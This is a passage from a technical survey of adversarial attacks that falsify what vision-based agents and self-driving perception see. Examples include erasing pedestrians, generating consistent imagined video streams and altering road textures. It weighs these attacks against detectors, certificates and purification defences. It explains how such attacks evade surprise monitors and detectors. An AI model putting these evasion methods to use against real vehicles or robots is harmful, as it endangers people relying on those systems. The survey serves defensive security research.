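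The table gives average scores over ten runs, with attacks at every step. In Pong, −21 is the worst possible score.

| Agent | Attack | Pong | Freeway | Doom | AirSim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undefended | None | 21.0 | 34.1 | 75.4 | 40.3 |
| Undefended | SHIFT-O | −21.0 | 1.2 | −354.0 | 9.8 |
| Undefended | SHIFT-I | −21.0 | 12.2 | −318.0 | 6.2 |
| SA-DQN | SHIFT-O | −21.0 | 19.4 | −375.0 | 5.4 |
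| SA-DQN | SHIFT-I | −20.8 | 19.4 | −337.0 | 3.7 |
| DP-DQN | SHIFT-O | −20.6 | 21.8 | −116.4 | 18.8 |
| DP-DQN | SHIFT-I | −21.0 | 10.6 | −303.0 | 4.8 |
| DMBP | SHIFT-O | −14.0 | 22.0 | −184.8 | 20.8 |
| DMBP | SHIFT-I | −20.6 | 19.2 | −302.0 | 6.2 |

SA-DQN helped in Freeway, where the player has to cross a busy road, but hardly anywhere else. The diffusion-based defences kept about half of the undefended agent's normal AirSim score under SHIFT-O, but no more than about 15% under SHIFT-I. This fits the idea that defences relying on history are most vulnerable to a false history. The undefended Freeway agent, by contrast, did worse under SHIFT-O than under SHIFT-I.

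Some of the averages come from runs with very different scores. DMBP's Doom score under SHIFT-O had a standard deviation of 231.7, so the attack ruined some runs and did much less damage in others.

SHIFT can also attack only at the steps where the best and worst actions differ most in value. With attacks on a quarter of the steps, SHIFT-O lowered DMBP's Doom score only to 65.4, while SHIFT-I lowered it to −256.2. Between attacks, SHIFT-O passes on the true frame, which gives the agent a chance to recover. SHIFT-I keeps generating imagined frames, without value guidance, so that the false scene stays consistent. The agent therefore sees false frames on more than a quarter of the steps under SHIFT-I.

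#### Comparison with pixel attacks

In Freeway, DP-DQN was tested against several older attacks. PGD, a standard pixel perturbation attack, takes repeated small steps within a budget. The rotation attack turns the picture by one degree. Similarity compares the false frame with the true one, and 1 means identical.

| Attack on DP-DQN | Score | Actions changed | Similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
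| PGD, maximum change 1/255 | 30.0 | 3.5% | 0.997 |
| PGD, maximum change 15/255 | 29.0 | 3.2% | 0.746 |
| Rotation by one degree | 27.2 | 26.9% | 0.824 |
| SHIFT-O | 21.8 | 22.8% | 0.999 |
| SHIFT-I | 10.6 | 51.4% | 0.990 |

Raising PGD's budget fifteenfold made the picture visibly noisy but lowered the score by only one more point. The noise did not change where the cars appeared to be, and the defence could remove it. Rotation changed more actions than SHIFT-O but lowered the score less, probably because SHIFT's value guidance steers toward the most harmful actions.

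A test with a different type of policy in a simple highway simulator gave a similar result. With DMBP, the agent scored 22.5 without an attack, 16.8 under a pixel attack, 4.4 under SHIFT-O and 2.5 under SHIFT-I.

Newer defences do not necessarily cover such attacks. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) presents a defence that tracks which true states are consistent with the agent's history, but explicitly excludes diffusion attacks that exceed its perturbation budget.

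#### Detectability and running time

Sun and colleagues tried two automatic detectors in Freeway, both of which use the Wasserstein distance between successive frames. One raises an alarm after three unusually large distances in a row, and the other adds up smaller excesses over time. Both caught every pixel attack with the 15/255 budget and missed both versions of SHIFT. They also missed the one-degree rotation, which suggests they are weak.

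The team also tested DIRE, a method for recognising diffusion-generated images. It adds noise to an image, has a diffusion model denoise it, and measures the difference from the original. A diffusion model usually reproduces generated images more closely than real ones. DIRE flagged more than 95% of ordinary diffusion images in Pong and Freeway but only 3% to 5% of SHIFT's. This may be because the value guidance pushes SHIFT's images away from what the diffusion model would normally produce. The detector had trained on clean frames and ordinary diffusion images, so the test did not measure how well it would do after training on SHIFT's images.

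SHIFT takes about 0.2 seconds to generate a frame. The pixel attacks take about 0.02 seconds, and an earlier type of diffusion model took about 5 seconds. SHIFT can therefore supply five small grey frames per second, which is fast enough for an agent that makes no more than five decisions per second. At that rate, a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour moves 2.8 metres between frames.

### The claimed three-way trade-off

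According to Sun and colleagues, existing attacks achieve at most two of three properties: semantic change, history alignment and trajectory-faithfulness. Faint pixel perturbations are history-aligned and trajectory-faithful but don't change the scene's semantics. SHIFT-O changes the semantics and is trajectory-faithful, but objects may vanish abruptly between frames. SHIFT-I changes the semantics and is history-aligned, but it drifts from the real scene.

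This "fundamental trilemma", as they call it, is a pattern in existing attacks. They offer no proof that it holds for every attack, and they describe finding one that does better on all three as an open problem. Their evidence is that no attack came first on every measure in Freeway, which doesn't show that no attack can satisfy all three definitions. On history alignment, SHIFT-O scored 0.89 and SHIFT-I 0.84 (in thousandths, lower is better), with standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.3, so the test barely separated them.

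The definitions allow all three properties at once. Suppose a pedestrian is about to step out from behind a parked van, and the attacker erases them from every frame in which they would be visible. The scene is false, but each new frame of empty road plausibly follows from the earlier ones. Only the pedestrian's pixels differ from the truth, so the stream is also trajectory-faithful unless δ₂ is very small.

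A false scene conflicts with the agent's earlier observations if the agent has already seen what the attacker wants to hide. A conflict can also arise later, when the false fact should affect something else in view. For example, if an attacker adds a cup to a robot's camera feed and the robot reaches for it, the gripper closes on air. The attacker must then either show the gripper failing to hold a visible cup, which is inconsistent, or show it lifting the cup, which makes the feed differ even more from the real scene.

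A fixed camera makes it easier to combine the properties. In *Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems*, Hasan, Salek and colleagues (2026) erased road users from video of an intersection in South Carolina. In the system they studied, a roadside computer detects pedestrians and warns approaching vehicles. The attack finds each object in the live video and covers it with empty background copied from a recent frame, as in the earlier workbench example. It does not use a diffusion model.

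The altered frames had a similarity score above 0.996 when compared with the originals. The attack removed up to 97.59% of one detector's detections and succeeded in 94.48% of frames. It processed roughly 6 to 14 frames per second, taking 0.074 to 0.172 seconds for each. The attack can start as soon as a person enters the view, so the footage doesn't have to show them disappearing partway across the road.

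However, these figures describe individual frames, and a 5.5% failure rate means about one failure every 18 frames. At ten frames per second, an erased pedestrian could briefly reappear about every two seconds, which a detector that compares successive frames might flag. The method also relies on the camera staying still, so it doesn't show that all three properties are achievable for a moving car.

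### When no detector can work

Attackers who want to avoid detection need to know how consistent a false stream has to be. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, answer this with information theory. They treat everything the agent observes and does in one run as a single random outcome, called a trajectory. Let P be the probability distribution of trajectories without an attack and Q the distribution under attack. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart they are:

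KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln[P(x) / Q(x)]

The sum runs over all possible trajectories x, and the result is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

This number limits every detector that uses only the trajectory, however clever it is. If a detector has a false-alarm rate f and catches a share d of attacks, then

f · ln(f / d) + (1 − f) · ln[(1 − f) / (1 − d)] ≤ KL(P‖Q)

Suppose a car's owner tolerates false alarms on 3% of drives. No detector can then catch more than about 17% of attacks if the divergence is 0.1, or about 69% if it is 1. When frames are independent, their divergences add up, so a flaw that adds 0.01 per frame adds 0.1 over ten frames and 1 over a hundred. Small inconsistencies that are hard to detect in a short clip can therefore become easier to detect in a long one.

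A large divergence does not guarantee detection. Suppose a pedestrian is present on one third of a car's approaches to a crosswalk, and an attacker always erases them. The divergence is infinite because the attack completely removes a sight that normally occurs. Yet on any single approach, the car sees an empty crosswalk, as it would two thirds of the time without the attack. From that one view, a detector with a 3% false alarm rate could catch at most 4.5% of attacks. It would need many approaches to notice that pedestrians had stopped appearing.

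To stay undetectable over many approaches as well, the attacker would have to show the car pedestrians as often as they really appear. They could erase every real pedestrian and add a false one on half of the approaches where the crosswalk is empty. The car would then see a pedestrian on ½ × ⅔ = ⅓ of approaches, the same fraction as without an attack. Franzmeyer and colleagues use an abstract example with the same probabilities. Without an attack, the agent earns an average reward of 1. An attacker who always lies reduces this to 0, while one who preserves the frequencies does slightly less damage, reducing it to ⅙.

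#### Perfect illusory attacks

If the divergence is zero, the inequality implies that d = f. The alarm then goes off equally often with and without an attack, so the attack can't be detected from the stream alone. Franzmeyer and colleagues call this a perfect illusory attack and show how to construct one.

In the CartPole task, the agent moves a cart left and right to balance a pole on it. The attacker reports a mirror image of the true starting position, so a pole leaning left appears to lean right. The attacker then ignores the real pole and simulates how the mirrored one would respond to the agent's actions. The agent sees itself balancing the simulated pole while the real one falls. Because left and right starts are equally common and the simulation obeys the true physics, nothing the agent observes is statistically unusual.

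The agents in these tests had a detector that used a learned model of the task's dynamics and was tuned for a false-alarm rate of 3%. The table gives the average reward and, in brackets, the share of runs that the detector flagged. The conventional attack, SA-MDP, had a large perturbation budget.

| Task | No attack | Conventional attack | Perfect illusory attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CartPole | 500.0 (3.2%) | 9.3 (100%) | 30.1 (3.1%) |
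| Pendulum | −189.4 (3.2%) | −1387.0 (100%) | −1204.8 (3.0%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2594.6 (3.1%) | −1643.8 (100%) | 5.9 (2.9%) |
| Hopper | 958.1 (2.8%) | −761.5 (95.6%) | 679.2 (3.1%) |

Mirroring the starting state makes the illusory attack undetectable, but not always effective. The attack was nearly as harmful as the conventional one in CartPole and Pendulum, but in Hopper the agent lost only 29% of its reward.

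A study with ten people gave a similar result. They watched short clips of CartPole and Pendulum and judged whether each showed the same system as an introductory video. They rejected 34% of the clips without an attack, 81% of those under the conventional attack, and 32% of those under a learned version of the illusory attack that allows a small divergence.

The observations in these tasks were lists of up to 17 numbers, not images, and the attacker had an exact simulator. Sun and colleagues say the method does not scale to images. SHIFT-I replaces the exact simulator with a learned diffusion model, and a detector could pick up that model's errors.

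SHIFT's definition of history alignment is much looser than requiring zero divergence, because each frame only has to be possible. If a traffic light is green on half of a car's arrivals, a false green light is always possible, but the probability of ten in a row is 1 in 1,024. A history-aligned stream can therefore be detectable even though no single step breaks a rule.

The impossibility result holds only when the attacker controls everything the agent observes. A true reading from another sensor could expose the illusion. According to Sun and colleagues, even one true frame before the harm occurs could expose SHIFT-I.

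### Detectors that predict the next observation

A detector can check for consistency over time by predicting what the agent should see next and comparing the prediction with the frame it receives. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight* (2017) describes an early version, in which a network predicts the current frame from previous frames and actions. The policy then processes both the predicted and received frames, and the detector raises an alarm if the resulting action probabilities differ too much. It therefore responds to edits that affect the agent's actions, such as erasing a pedestrian, but may ignore the removal of a litter bin.

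More recent detectors use a world model, a network that learns how observations change in response to an agent's actions. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2023) derives an alarm threshold from the gap between the observations the model predicts and those the agent receives. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, 2025) measures surprise as the KL divergence between the model's description of the situation after a new observation and the description it predicted beforehand.

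One large surprise may be enough for an alarm, but small ones need adding up. A common method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which Franzmeyer and colleagues also used:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + uₜ − b)

Here uₜ is the surprise at time t, and b is an allowance slightly above the normal level. Suppose normal surprise is 1, b is 1.5, the alarm goes off when C exceeds 4, and the attack starts in frame 3.

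| What the camera feed shows | Surprise in frames 1 to 7 | Running total C | Alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A nearby pedestrian vanishes | 1, 1, 7, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 5.5, 5, 4.5, 4, 3.5 | Frame 3 |
| A distant pedestrian vanishes | 1, 1, 3, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1.5, 1, 0.5, 0, 0 | None |
| Every frame is slightly wrong | 1, 1, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Frame 7 |
| A fully consistent imagined drive | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | None |

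When an edit makes a pedestrian vanish, nearly all the evidence is in the frame where the pedestrian disappears. Later frames show the same empty road as the frames before them, so measured surprise returns to normal. A detector that misses the disappearance may not detect the edit later.

*AD²* (2026) describes a learned detector for self-driving cars that checks for consistency between two successive time steps and between cameras with overlapping views. Comparing successive frames could reveal an object that vanishes between them, but it would not expose a generated drive in which every pair of frames is consistent.

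### Evidence on surprise as an alarm

*Spoofing the Latent State* (Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest test of consistent deception. It describes an attack on LeWorldModel, a world model that a simulated robot uses to plan how to push a block to a target position. With white-box access, the attackers added faint noise that made the model encode the block in the wrong place. The attack perturbs pixels, but it raises the same question for the model's surprise monitor as a scene edit does, because the encoded observation represents a false scene.

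Noise of at most 4/255 in the live camera frames cut the planner's success rate from 87% to 35%. When Bhosikar and colleagues altered a single frame, surprise rose to 23 to 116 times its normal level, and the monitor detected every case at a 5% false-alarm rate. When they altered all the frames consistently, surprise rose to only 3.4 to 5.6 times normal, and the monitor detected 44% to 59% of clips, depending on noise strength.

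The remaining surprise suggests that the false scenes were not fully consistent. A generator that models how the false scene should change over time, as SHIFT-I does, might leave less surprise. Nobody appears to have tested SHIFT-I against this monitor.

The monitor also cannot detect changes to the goal picture given to the planner, because the model never predicts that picture. Altering only the goal picture reduced success to 32%. A VLM planner that plans from a single photograph has a similar weakness, because there is no earlier frame to predict the photograph from.

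Zollicoffer and colleagues report more encouraging results for damaged images. In two simulators, including the driving simulator CARLA, surprise rose with the amount of noise. Their agent ignored the sensors that caused the most surprise and kept more of its performance than the agents they compared it with. In these multi-sensor tests, at least one sensor always worked properly. The faults included glare, blocked views and delays, but no plausible false scenes.

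Discarding surprising sensor readings could backfire against a consistent false scene. Once an agent has followed an imagined drive for a while, its world model predicts that the drive will continue. A true reading from another sensor might then be the most surprising one, and the agent would discard it. The agent could also discard readings of a real child running into the road.

#### Surprise and physical impossibility

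A detector of this kind assumes that a video model's prediction error is higher for impossible events than for possible ones. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) tests this with a method adapted from research on infants. It records the prediction error of a video model, V-JEPA, at each moment, for example when a ball rolls behind a screen and never reappears. V-JEPA predicts an internal description of the coming frames rather than their pixels.

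Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims in Video World Models?*, ran a stricter test on a successor, V-JEPA 2. They rendered a sphere falling towards either a solid platform or an opening. In each case, the sphere either stopped at platform height, which is possible only on the platform, or kept falling, which is possible only through the opening. The model's average error was higher for stopping in both cases, so it was lower when the sphere passed through the solid platform than when it landed on it.

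A fixed alarm threshold, chosen on separate clips, gave a balanced accuracy of 53.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. It raised false alarms on about 69% of the clips of possible events, including every normal landing. Hristov and colleagues conclude that the model's error partly reflects how hard a movement is to predict. For a car, a pedestrian who suddenly starts running could therefore produce a larger error than one who vanishes. A detector would then have to account for how much error is normal in each kind of scene instead of using a single threshold.

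*Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) points out that averaging error over the whole picture can hide whether the surprise came from the impossible event or from something else in the scene, so it measures error only where the event is visible. If a vanished pedestrian covers 0.1% of a frame and the error there is 50 times its normal level, the average over the whole frame rises by only about 5%. The benchmark's annotations mark the region in advance, but a detector on a robot would have to search the whole picture, and each extra region it checks is another chance for a false alarm.

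An attacker can also make a disappearance less abrupt by waiting until the pedestrian walks behind a parked van, then never showing them come out. The detector can catch this only if it keeps track of the hidden pedestrian. *IntPhys 2* (2025) tracked V-JEPA's surprise frame by frame in a scene with a hidden ball. The model's input included frames showing the ball, but retaining that information from almost 200 frames earlier appeared to be too difficult.

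The agent's own movements may offer a better check. Hristov and colleagues gave three world models the wrong action for a video, such as the reverse of the real one, and prediction error rose in all three. When a car brakes, the road should approach more slowly, so a feed that continues at the old speed would be suspicious. SHIFT-I may be vulnerable to this check because it leaves out the agent's latest action when it generates a harmful frame. This allows more freedom in generating the frame, but the result may not match what the agent has just done. The two stream detectors that SHIFT-I evaded compared only successive images and ignored actions. An attacker could respond by including the latest action, though this would reduce that freedom, and the perfect illusory attack already simulates the effect of every action the agent takes.

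## Why checks for pixel perturbations miss scene edits

Checking a scene for consistency over time requires a stream of frames. Most tests and defences for vision models handle one image at a time, and researchers designed them with pixel perturbations in mind. The argument that they miss factual scene edits has four premises:

1. A norm-based test or certificate covers only changes within a perturbation budget.
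2. A scene edit exceeds the budgets in practical use.
3. Filters and purification remove what looks unnatural, and a good edit looks natural.
4. When an edit falsifies a relevant fact, the right action for the edited image differs from the right action for the original, so a test should not demand an unchanged output.

When a scene edit changes the right action, a stronger version of a pixel-perturbation check would require the wrong action. This is a deeper problem than a small perturbation budget or a weak filter, which better engineering might fix.

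### An erased pedestrian in numbers

Suppose a car's camera delivers colour frames of 1280 by 720 pixels, and an attacker erases a pedestrian who is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall. A common score for the similarity of two images is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), measured in decibels. With pixel values from 0 to 1, it is

PSNR = −10 · log₁₀(mean squared change)

Higher scores mean more similar images. If the score inside the filled rectangle is 15.6 dB, a figure from work covered in the next section, then the mean squared change there is 10^(−1.56) ≈ 0.0275. Its square root is 0.166, or about 42/255. At least one pixel value must change by at least that much, because a set of numbers can't all be smaller than their root mean square.

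The rectangle holds 4,000 of the frame's 921,600 pixels. If the attacker leaves the rest untouched, the mean squared change over the whole frame is 230 times smaller than over the rectangle alone, which raises the score by 23.6 dB to 39.2 dB. Each pixel has three colour values, so the Euclidean size of the edit is √(12,000 × 0.0275) ≈ 18.2.

For comparison, take a pixel perturbation that shifts every value in the frame by 8/255, a typical budget for the maximum change.

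| Measure | Erased pedestrian | Every value shifted by 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole-frame PSNR | 39.2 dB | 30.1 dB |
| Euclidean size | 18.2 | 52.2 |
| Largest change to any value | At least 42/255 | 8/255 |
| Within a maximum-change budget of 8/255? | No | Yes |

The erasure is the smaller change by PSNR, which averages over 2.8 million values, because 99.6% of the pixels are identical. Its maximum change is at least five times over budget, because that norm depends only on the value that changed most. PSNR and the Euclidean norm both use the total squared change, but only PSNR divides it by the number of values. The 39 dB and 18.2 figures therefore describe the same edit on different scales, and neither indicates that a person is missing.

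Some scene edits are smaller. At the same contrast, erasing a distant pedestrian of 5 by 12 pixels makes a change with a Euclidean size of only 2.2. Erasing someone in a grey coat on grey asphalt might change pixel values by only a few 255ths. Edits to clearly visible objects at ordinary distances therefore exceed practical budgets, but some edits to small or faint objects fall within them.

### Certificates end at their radius

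A model that passes an attack test has withstood only the attacks that somebody tried. A certificate proves that no change within a stated set can alter the model's output. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) describes randomised smoothing as the "gold standard" for changes limited by the Euclidean norm.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave the method its usual form. The defender makes many copies of an image, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, and returns the label that an ordinary classifier gives most often. If that label has a probability of at least p under the noise, no perturbation with a Euclidean size below

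R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the result. Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.33 ≈ 1.16.

The proof covers the worst classifier that fits the observed probability. A perturbation δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, which lowers the label's probability most when the boundary between two labels is a flat surface perpendicular to δ. The probability then drops to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than R. Cohen and colleagues also proved that R can't be increased without knowing more about the classifier, because for every larger perturbation some classifier with the same probabilities would switch labels.

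On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct labels for 49% of images at radius 0.5, 37% at radius 1, 19% at radius 2 and 12% at radius 3. Later methods remove the noise with a diffusion model before classifying. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) lists 54.3% at radius 1 and 29.5% at radius 2 for one of these methods, which took about 26 minutes per image.

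Part of the difficulty is that strong noise allows a large radius but destroys detail, which lowers accuracy at small radii. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses a second smoothed model to choose the noise level for each image. On ImageNet, this improved accuracy by 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, but these radii are still far below 18.2.

Suppose the classifier gave the same label to 99.9% of the noisy copies. Certifying a radius of 18.2 would then require a σ of 18.2 / 3.09 ≈ 5.9, almost six times the difference between black and white.

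That comparison is somewhat unfair to smoothing, because the smoothing results are for much smaller images. As Cohen and colleagues point out, a high-resolution image can tolerate more noise before its content disappears. Averaging neighbouring pixels to shrink the frame to about 50,000 pixels, the size of a standard ImageNet input, would reduce the size of the erasure to at most 4.2. That would probably still exceed the radius of 3, but by a factor of at most 1.4 rather than six.

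### An unchanged output is the wrong demand

Imagine that a future method could certify a radius of 18.2 or more. Let x be the frame with the pedestrian and x′ a genuine photograph of the same crosswalk when it is empty, at a distance of 18.2 from x. A competent model outputs "brake" for x and "drive on" for x′. The certified regions around the two frames can't overlap, since any image in both would need both outputs. The two radii therefore add up to at most 18.2:

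R(x) + R(x′) ≤ ‖x − x′‖

If a certificate around x, the image with the pedestrian, extended to x′, the image without the pedestrian, it would prove that the model gives the same output for both. But a good model has to change its output at x′, and successfully erasing the pedestrian from x produces an image very close to x′.

A test that counts every changed output as a failure would give high scores to models that ignore the scene. For example, some robot policies kept reaching for a bottle's usual place after testers had removed the bottle, and they would do well on such a test.

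One approach is to certify robustness to meaningful changes, such as rotations, instead of arbitrary ones. These changes can have a large norm, but *TSS* (2020) notes that a few parameters control them, so a certificate can cover a range of angles instead of all pixel changes up to a given norm. According to *GSmooth* (2022), early methods of this kind handled only simple transformations such as translation and rotation. Later work extended randomized smoothing to vision-language models, but *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) evaluates only norm-bounded and geometric changes and acknowledges that these can't capture every perturbation strategy.

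Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, let the user describe in words the change to check. Their method works on models like CLIP, which represent images and texts as vectors and choose the label whose vector is closest to the image's. The vectors for two prompts, such as "a photo of a gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza", define a plane. The method rotates the part of the image's vector that lies in this plane, keeps the rest fixed, and calculates exactly where the closest label changes. In their example, the label stays "gyoza" for 77% of the way to the triangular version and then becomes "samosa".

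The calculation locates the switch, but someone still has to decide whether it is a mistake. A dumpling that has become triangular enough might look more like a samosa. If the prompts describe an occupied and an empty crosswalk, a switch from "brake" to "drive on" would be correct. The guarantee also covers only vectors along one calculated path, and an edited photograph's vector may not lie on that path.

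Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, learn the relevant changes from data. They find the 500 nearest neighbours of each image in a collection and measure the directions in which those neighbours vary. They then add noise along these directions, in proportion to the variation. The certified region becomes an ellipsoid that extends furthest in the directions in which the neighbours vary most.

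Niazi and colleagues tested a classifier that decides whether a person in a photograph is smiling. At a noise setting of 0.5, the new method certified correct labels for 92% of the images, compared with 45% for ordinary smoothing. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the two noise settings do not produce changes of equal size. More importantly, they list altered smiles and opened or closed mouths among the changes their noise produces, and if the smile disappears, the label "smiling" ought to change.

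The result does not certify the wrong label for a face that has lost its smile. With 100 noisy samples per image, the certified radius is at most about 1.5σ in the method's rescaled coordinates, while a typical noise sample across 500 directions has a length of about 22σ. The visibly altered faces are noise samples, so most of them lie far outside the certified region. But the example shows that "natural variation" is hard to learn from data, because real photographs also vary in the attribute the classifier is supposed to detect.

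Semantic certificates are useful for irrelevant edits, such as an added litter bin, where it would be valuable to guarantee that the agent's action stays the same. The tester has to decide beforehand which edits are relevant, as in the metamorphic tests that treat an added object differently from a moved target.

### Patches with arbitrary content

Some certificates protect against patch attacks, in which the attacker may change pixels by any amount but only inside one bounded region. The erased pedestrian fills a rectangle of only 40 by 100 pixels, so a patch certificate might seem to cover the edit.

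Most of these defences use masks. The defender hides one part of the image at a time, choosing the positions so that at least one mask completely covers any patch up to a certain size. Lu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *CertVLA*, adapted the idea to vision-language-action models. For each mask position i, the policy produces a movement Aᵢ. The defence then adds a second mask at every position j and computes Aᵢⱼ. It accepts Aᵢ only if

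d(Aᵢⱼ, Aᵢ) ≤ τ · Qᵢⱼ for every j

where d is the difference between two movements, Qᵢⱼ is how much that pair of masks usually changes the movement in runs without an attack, and τ is a tolerance set from further clean runs. One of the second masks must cover the patch. The accepted movement is therefore close to one that the policy would make without receiving any of the attacker's pixels, whatever the patch contains.

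In simulated tests with patch attacks, four policies completed 83.5% to 94% of tasks under this defence. Between 61.75% and 94% of all runs were both successful and certified at every step. In ten trials with a real arm, the patch reduced success from 90% to 40%, and the defence raised it to 60%, with 30% certified. Success rates fell when the researchers certified larger patches with masks of the same size. In a separate test, they also fell when the masks grew, because larger masks hide more of the scene.

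The certificate guarantees only that the agent's actions are consistent with a masked view. To guarantee that the agent completes the task, Lu and colleagues must also assume that such actions are good enough for the task. Erasing a relevant object breaks this assumption. Masking the false asphalt removes the attacker's pixels but doesn't restore the pedestrian to the image.

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) defends object detectors against patches. It divides the image along horizontal and vertical lines, runs the detector on each half separately, and merges the results, so that a patch in one half can't suppress a detection in the other. It guarantees detection of at least part of the object, but its threat model explicitly rules out a patch that hides the whole object, because not even a human could then detect it.

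Patch certificates are more promising against added objects, but they can also make a robot ignore a real one. If an attacker inserts a box into a picture of an empty corridor, one mask will cover it, and the movement the robot chooses under that mask will suit the real corridor. The procedure treats a real box of the same size the same way. Any mask that leaves the box visible fails the check, because adding a second mask over the box changes the movement. A mask that covers the box passes, and the robot drives on. Lu and colleagues did not test this case, but it follows from the acceptance rule whenever one mask can cover an obstacle and the robot's movement depends on that obstacle.

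Their high success rates may also be partly due to memorised object positions. The simulated tasks come from LIBERO, the benchmark that LIBERO-PRO alters, and hiding an object has little effect on a policy that goes to the object's usual place anyway.

A defence can also raise an alarm instead of recovering the correct output. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that guarantees a warning for every harmful patched version of a certified image. But if erasing someone from a crosswalk produces exactly the frame a camera would record when the crosswalk is empty, a detector that warns on the edited frame will also warn on the genuine one.

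Patch certificates also assume a known maximum patch size. *CertMask* (2025) leaves video and patches of unknown size to future work, and Xiang and colleagues say that nobody can certify robustness against an attacker with unlimited capability. An instruction-based editor that redraws the whole frame violates the assumption that the attack is confined to a single region, even if the visible change is small.

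### Filters and purification

A defender can also clean every image before the model receives it. JPEG compression discards fine detail that people barely notice. A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. If one pixel in a group of nine has the value 0.9 and the others are 0.4, the filter returns 0.4. Both methods can disrupt finely tuned noise, but they change little in a patch of smooth asphalt that matches the asphalt around it.

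Purification uses a generative model for the same purpose. Alotaibi and Ahmed call DiffPure, which appeared earlier in tests of edited photographs, the "canonical" diffusion-based defence for images. DiffPure adds noise to an image, then restores what is likely in a natural picture. A pattern tuned to mislead one network is unlikely in a natural picture, so DiffPure does not restore most of it.

Purification leaves the empty crosswalk as it is, because asphalt between white stripes is likely. To restore the missing pedestrian, the purifier would have to paint in a person without any evidence in the image, and it would do the same to real pictures of empty crosswalks. An added box is clearly visible in the image, so it should survive light noise. Noise heavy enough to erase it would also erase real boxes of similar size and contrast. Consistent with this, SHIFT greatly reduced the scores of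 agents with diffusion-based defences.

Purification is not fully reliable against pixel perturbations either. *Keep It Real* (2025) estimated a worst-case accuracy of 14.1% for a diffusion purifier after 100 rounds of attack optimisation, but the test used a weakened version of the defence and a small part of ImageNet. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that purifiers rarely restore the original image. They mostly make the perturbation smoother and more uniform, and diffusion purifiers also noticeably change clean images. A robot that purifies every frame might therefore miss small, distant objects even without an attack.

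### MIRAGE: natural-looking changes to the road

*Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion*, the study of altered shadows and road texture mentioned earlier, provides the most direct test of these filters against natural-looking changes. Its method, MIRAGE, attacks MapTR, a network that uses images from six cameras around a car to map nearby lane dividers, road boundaries and pedestrian crossings. The attacker has white-box access to MapTR but not to the software that plans the car's path.

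MIRAGE encodes each camera image into a latent and adds a small change that starts at zero. It then partly noises the latent, and a diffusion model trained on driving scenes denoises it, guided by the true road layout, which is meant to keep the lanes in place. MapTR predicts a map from the six edited images, and a loss measures how close that map is to the one the attacker wants. Every stage is differentiable, so the attacker can use the gradient of the loss to adjust the changes to the latents, then repeat the process. A second loss, based on CLIP, can steer the search towards shadows or wet asphalt and away from warped cars and buildings.

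The attacker may want MapTR to miss real road boundaries or to report false ones. The researchers tested each goal on 100 scenes from nuScenes, a public collection of driving data. They compared MIRAGE with the pixel attack PGD and with an adversarial patch beside the road. They then ran a simple route planner on the resulting maps.

| Result | PGD | Roadside patch | MIRAGE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
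| Removal: boundaries detected per scene (8.14 without attack) | 2.28 | 6.58 | 3.44 |
| Removal: planned paths that cross a road boundary | 55% | 39% | 52% |
| Injection: change in boundaries detected per scene | −1.82 | −0.06 | +1.88 |
| Injection: planned paths that cross a road boundary | 11% | 3% | 15% |
| Injection: planned paths that stop early or swerve | 25% | 5% | 33% |

MIRAGE removed 57.7% of boundary detections, fewer than PGD's 72.0%, but it was the only attack that added any. The study also reports that MIRAGE corrupted 96% of planned paths in the removal test, but this figure means little because it counts any path whose cost rose at all. By the same measure, the patch corrupted 87% of paths in the injection test while changing almost no detections.

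MapTR also makes many mistakes without an attacker. It missed at least one boundary or divider in 97.5% of 6,008 unaltered nuScenes samples, though most of these errors were too small to affect the route. Among samples selected for especially bad errors, up to 28% of planned paths left the road.

The researchers tested the images from the removal attacks on VAD, a driving model that plans directly from camera images and that they had not used in the search. MIRAGE shifted VAD's planned path by an average of 0.54 metres, compared with 0.46 for PGD and the patch.

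#### Tests against filters

The researchers next passed the altered images through JPEG compression, a median filter and DiffPure. For removal, recovery is the share of lost detections that the defence restored. For example, PGD reduced detections from 8.14 to 2.28, and the median filter raised them to 7.01, a recovery of (7.01 − 2.28) / (8.14 − 2.28) ≈ 81%.

| Defence | Lost detections recovered, PGD | Lost detections recovered, MIRAGE | Injected detections removed, MIRAGE |
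| --- | --- | --- | --- |
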